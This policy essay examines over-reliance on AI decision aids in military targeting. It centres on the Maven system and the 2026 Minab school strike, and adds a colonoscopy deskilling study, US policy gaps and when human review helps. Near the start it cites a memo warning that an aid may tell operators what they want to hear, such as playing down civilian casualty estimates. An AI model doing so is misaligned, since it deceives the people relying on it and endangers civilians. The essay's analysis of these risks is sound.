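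The last row of the table has no real parallel in air defense. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in a policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, that an aid may tell its operators what they want to hear, for instance by playing down civilian casualties when a higher estimate would complicate the mission. They base this on laboratory findings and cite no military case. The Vincennes crew had a display that stayed correct whatever they believed, though they failed to use it. An aid that told operators what they wanted to hear would weaken that safeguard. Suppose that an aid backs an analyst's suspicion 95% of the time when the suspicion is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement is then only about 1.4 times as likely when the suspicion is right as when it is wrong, so it should raise the analyst's confidence only slightly.

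### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding and managing targets. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program founded in 2017, and its main industry partner is the data company Palantir, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says this cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Defense One reported that the system includes Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

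The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Arms Control Association) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in 38 days. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the 38 days.

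These rates don't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked at once and could have prepared targets before the war. If 50 teams had done all the work on the first 1,000 targets that day, each team would have had 72 minutes per target, while five teams would have had about seven minutes. Public accounts don't give the actual number of teams. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems mostly performed as programmed, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

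On the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts are higher. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though the head of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

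The building had once been part of a military base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up separating it from the base, and later satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink, The New York Times (2026) reported. The data Central Command received from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target. An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, officers should also have checked old target data against newer satellite imagery, and apparently did not do so adequately.

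### Did the staff trust Maven too much?

The first accounts blamed people and old data. Semafor's sources said in March that AI was not at fault, and pointed out that a reviewer who did not compare old and new images had little reason to doubt the label. In September, American officials described a Pentagon inquiry that also blamed over-reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to an American press report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

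That expectation is the best public evidence of over-trust in this case. It resembles how the Gettysburg crew interpreted a missing friendly mark. If Maven had no working check for outdated intelligence, the lack of a warning did not show that the intelligence was current.

But the evidence is weaker than it was for Gettysburg. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of late October, and the officials did not say whether the staff who handled this particular target held the mistaken belief. The bad outcome alone doesn't show automation bias, because someone who looked up the building by hand in the same database would have found the same wrong label. Investigators would need evidence that staff disregarded signs of a school because of Maven's output, or skipped a check they would have made without it.

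*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), published on *Opinio Juris*, another international law blog, argues that AI carried faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. This is plausible for a campaign at that pace. But the error about this building had already gone uncorrected for about ten years, so whether the argument applies here depends on whether anyone would have requested new imagery at a slower pace.

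The Pentagon had also cut the number of people whose job was to look for civilians. In 2025 it ended a program that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. A larger team might not have caught this error, but it would have had a reason to look for it even if everyone trusted Maven.

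Since the strike, Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, though it can't correct the official databases. Some staff had assumed they already had roughly this kind of warning. Central Command has also strengthened its reviews of planned targets.

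This should help, but it could also lead people to check less. Suppose 130 of 13,000 targets are based on outdated information. The detection rates below are invented.

| Who checks | Share of outdated targets caught | Outdated targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 70% | 39 |
| Maven alone | 80% | 26 |
| Both, independently | 94% | 8 |

If staff stop checking targets because Maven checks them, 26 outdated targets get through. That is fewer than before the change, but far more than the eight that would get through if staff kept checking too.

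### Why more deaths do not prove automation bias

Other evidence about Maven has the same limitation. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that, according to the survivor, killed two farm workers and maimed a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven may have detected the vehicle correctly, but the decision to attack should have depended on who was inside. A commander who treats a correct detection as proof of a threat is relying on the system for information it did not provide.

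Shabibi also compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the monitoring group Airwars counted 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths after. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and the rest from more deaths per strike.

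Even that remainder can't be attributed to Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where stricter limits on strikes no longer applied. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures are a good argument against claims that Maven made strikes safer, but they are almost no help in judging how far analysts trusted it.

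### A hospital aid and the doctors' own skill

Hospitals can often measure effects of decision aids that military staffs can't. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. During a bowel examination, the aid marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

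| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the aid arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterward, without the aid | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterward, with the aid | 734 | 25.3% |

The difference between the first two rows is worrying. Experienced doctors working without the aid found adenomas less often than they had a few months earlier. One explanation is that they had become used to the aid pointing out growths and searched less carefully without it.

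This would not be automation bias, because the doctors had no output to follow in those examinations. It may not be a loss of skill either, because their results with the aid were also below the earlier figure, which suggests that something else had changed. The centers were performing many more examinations, so the doctors may have been busier, or the patients may have been healthier. Only the use or non-use of the aid after it arrived was randomly assigned, and the difference between those two groups is small enough to be due to chance.

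Still, the study shows what an organization can learn by keeping some work unaided and measuring the results. A fall in the detection rate can be seen within months, while a missed adenoma may not be discovered for years. Rosen and Anderson-Samways raise the same worry about military analysts, whose ability to assess a target may fade if they keep deferring to an aid. Nobody has published comparable figures for Maven users.

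### What does US defense policy require?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves and weapons that attack targets a person has selected. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, it doesn't cover aids that analyze intelligence or recommend targets. An aid that narrows a thousand sites to ten makes many of the choices before a person begins, although the usual reason for excluding such aids is that a person still makes the decision.

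American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows the level of control to vary by system. Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't independently select or remove targets and that commanders decide on strikes. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes. Both accounts can be true, so requiring a human to decide would not by itself have protected the school.

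Use has grown faster than the rules:

- In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million because it expected more demand, DefenseScoop (2025) reported.
- That September, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) announced a license that gave all Marines access.
- In January 2026 the department's AI strategy accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as CNAS quotes it.
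- By March every regional command was using Maven, and a Pentagon memo made it a permanent program with stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

Congress has ordered a standard framework for assessing AI models, and a Pentagon team is to develop it. No rule yet requires a pause and an independent audit after an AI-supported strike causes grave civilian harm, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, the Air Force restricted firing within days, though this weakened missile defense.

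There is little public evidence about how operators are trained to use AI decision aids. *Lesson Plans — SL 1 Maven User* (2026), a draft marked unofficial that carries the name of US Army Europe and Africa, describes a one-day, eight-hour basic course. The draft's origin is unconfirmed, and a basic course would not show what targeting specialists learn. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to teach operators, commanders and technical staff how these aids fail, a kind of training Patriot crews did not get before 2003.

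Civilian organizations have plenty of advice about AI but have trouble applying it. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) describe how their research center reduced 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents to 258. They still found a large gap between what such documents recommend and what organizations do.

### When human review makes decisions worse

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security and even add errors. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, the pilot remains responsible but only monitors. The Navy tells the pilot to keep hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

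The argument can be made more exact. Let a be the share of the system's outputs that are right, k the share of its wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and u the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review improves accuracy only when

(1 − a) × k > a × u

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the system's errors and overturns 5% of its correct outputs.

| System alone | System with reviewer |
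|---|---|
| 80% right | 86% right |
| 95% right | 93% right |
| 99% right | 95% right |

A reviewer who makes a mediocre system more accurate introduces more errors than they correct when reviewing an excellent one. As AI aids improve, organizations that insist on reviewing every decision could therefore lose accuracy as well as time. They would do better to send people only the cases where human review is likely to improve the decision.

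But the formula treats both errors as equally bad and assumes that someone knows how accurate the system is in the conditions at hand. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. The technology changes quickly, so these figures shouldn't be taken as Maven's accuracy today, but they show why one overall score is a poor basis for removing the reviewer.

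The danger of delay also varies. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile may have no time for review. An officer who wrongly rejects a building as a target can often reconsider it the next day, since buildings usually stay where they are, but nobody can undo a mistaken strike on a school.

ARI, an AI policy group, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exemptions for urgent defense. The length of the delay matters less than what the reviewer can check during it. Five seconds would be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but not to find out that a building had become a school. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have had a full minute and still did not discover their error.

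Minab also supports a case for more automation. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that targeting experts think an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could have flagged the site for a person to examine. A computer can make that comparison for 13,000 targets, too many for a one-person team to check.

### Which features transfer?

| Institutional feature | Does it transfer? | What an organization would have to do |
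|---|---|---|
| Setting reliance by task | Yes | State separately how far staff may rely on each kind of output |
| Independent evidence | Yes | Use sources that don't draw on the same database |
| Practice on the system's own errors | With changes | Take errors from the current version, including missing warnings |
| Passing known faults to the next shift | With changes | Attach the fault to the record or output that it affects |
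| Retraining after updates | With changes | Give short, frequent lessons on what has changed |
| Freedom to challenge | With changes | Let junior staff put a case on hold while someone checks it |
| A commander's personal responsibility | With changes | Judge commanders on the checks they set up as well as on single decisions |
| Inspecting the written criteria | Not for learned models | Test the model in the conditions where people will use it |
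| Command by negation | Not at high volume | Require active approval of the riskiest cases |

The lesson that carries over most directly, from Patriot and its separate missile labels, is to decide how much to rely on a system for each task separately. An aid that is excellent at finding buildings may be unable to check whether its information about them is current. Palantir and some of Central Command's staff evidently disagreed about which of these tasks Maven performed. A one-page statement of what the system does not check would have taken little effort and helped even people with no general distrust of AI.

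Passing on known faults needs more adaptation. On Gettysburg it was a matter of one watch briefing the next, but in other organizations it may not be. Seven years and an unconnected database separated the analyst who noticed the school in 2019 from the people who later needed the warning, so a handover conversation could not have passed it on. The warning needed to be attached to the target's record, where anyone who opened it would see it.

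An organization that has users practice on an AI aid's errors needs to update the examples as the aid changes. A Maven user who learned in February 2026 that the system did not flag old intelligence would have been wrong by September. Retraining everyone after every small change would be impractical, but the organization could run the same test cases before and after each update and teach only the differences that affect users' decisions.

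Personal responsibility is harder to carry over when one person must approve many targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and a careful human review of each target at every stage. An Aegis captain who answers for a shot is usually judging one or two contacts. A commander who approves hundreds of targets a day can't examine each one, so holding that person responsible for them all may only lead to approvals being signed without real review. It would be fairer, and probably more useful, to ask whether the commander knew how many targets each reviewer was handling and how old the underlying images were.

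Hospitals can try these measures more easily than military staffs can. Hospitals can schedule work without the aid, compare the aid's answers with later test results and see whether training changes anything. Military staffs could run a similar test by mixing sites whose use is known to have changed into old target files, then counting how many of those changes reviewers catch with and without the aid.
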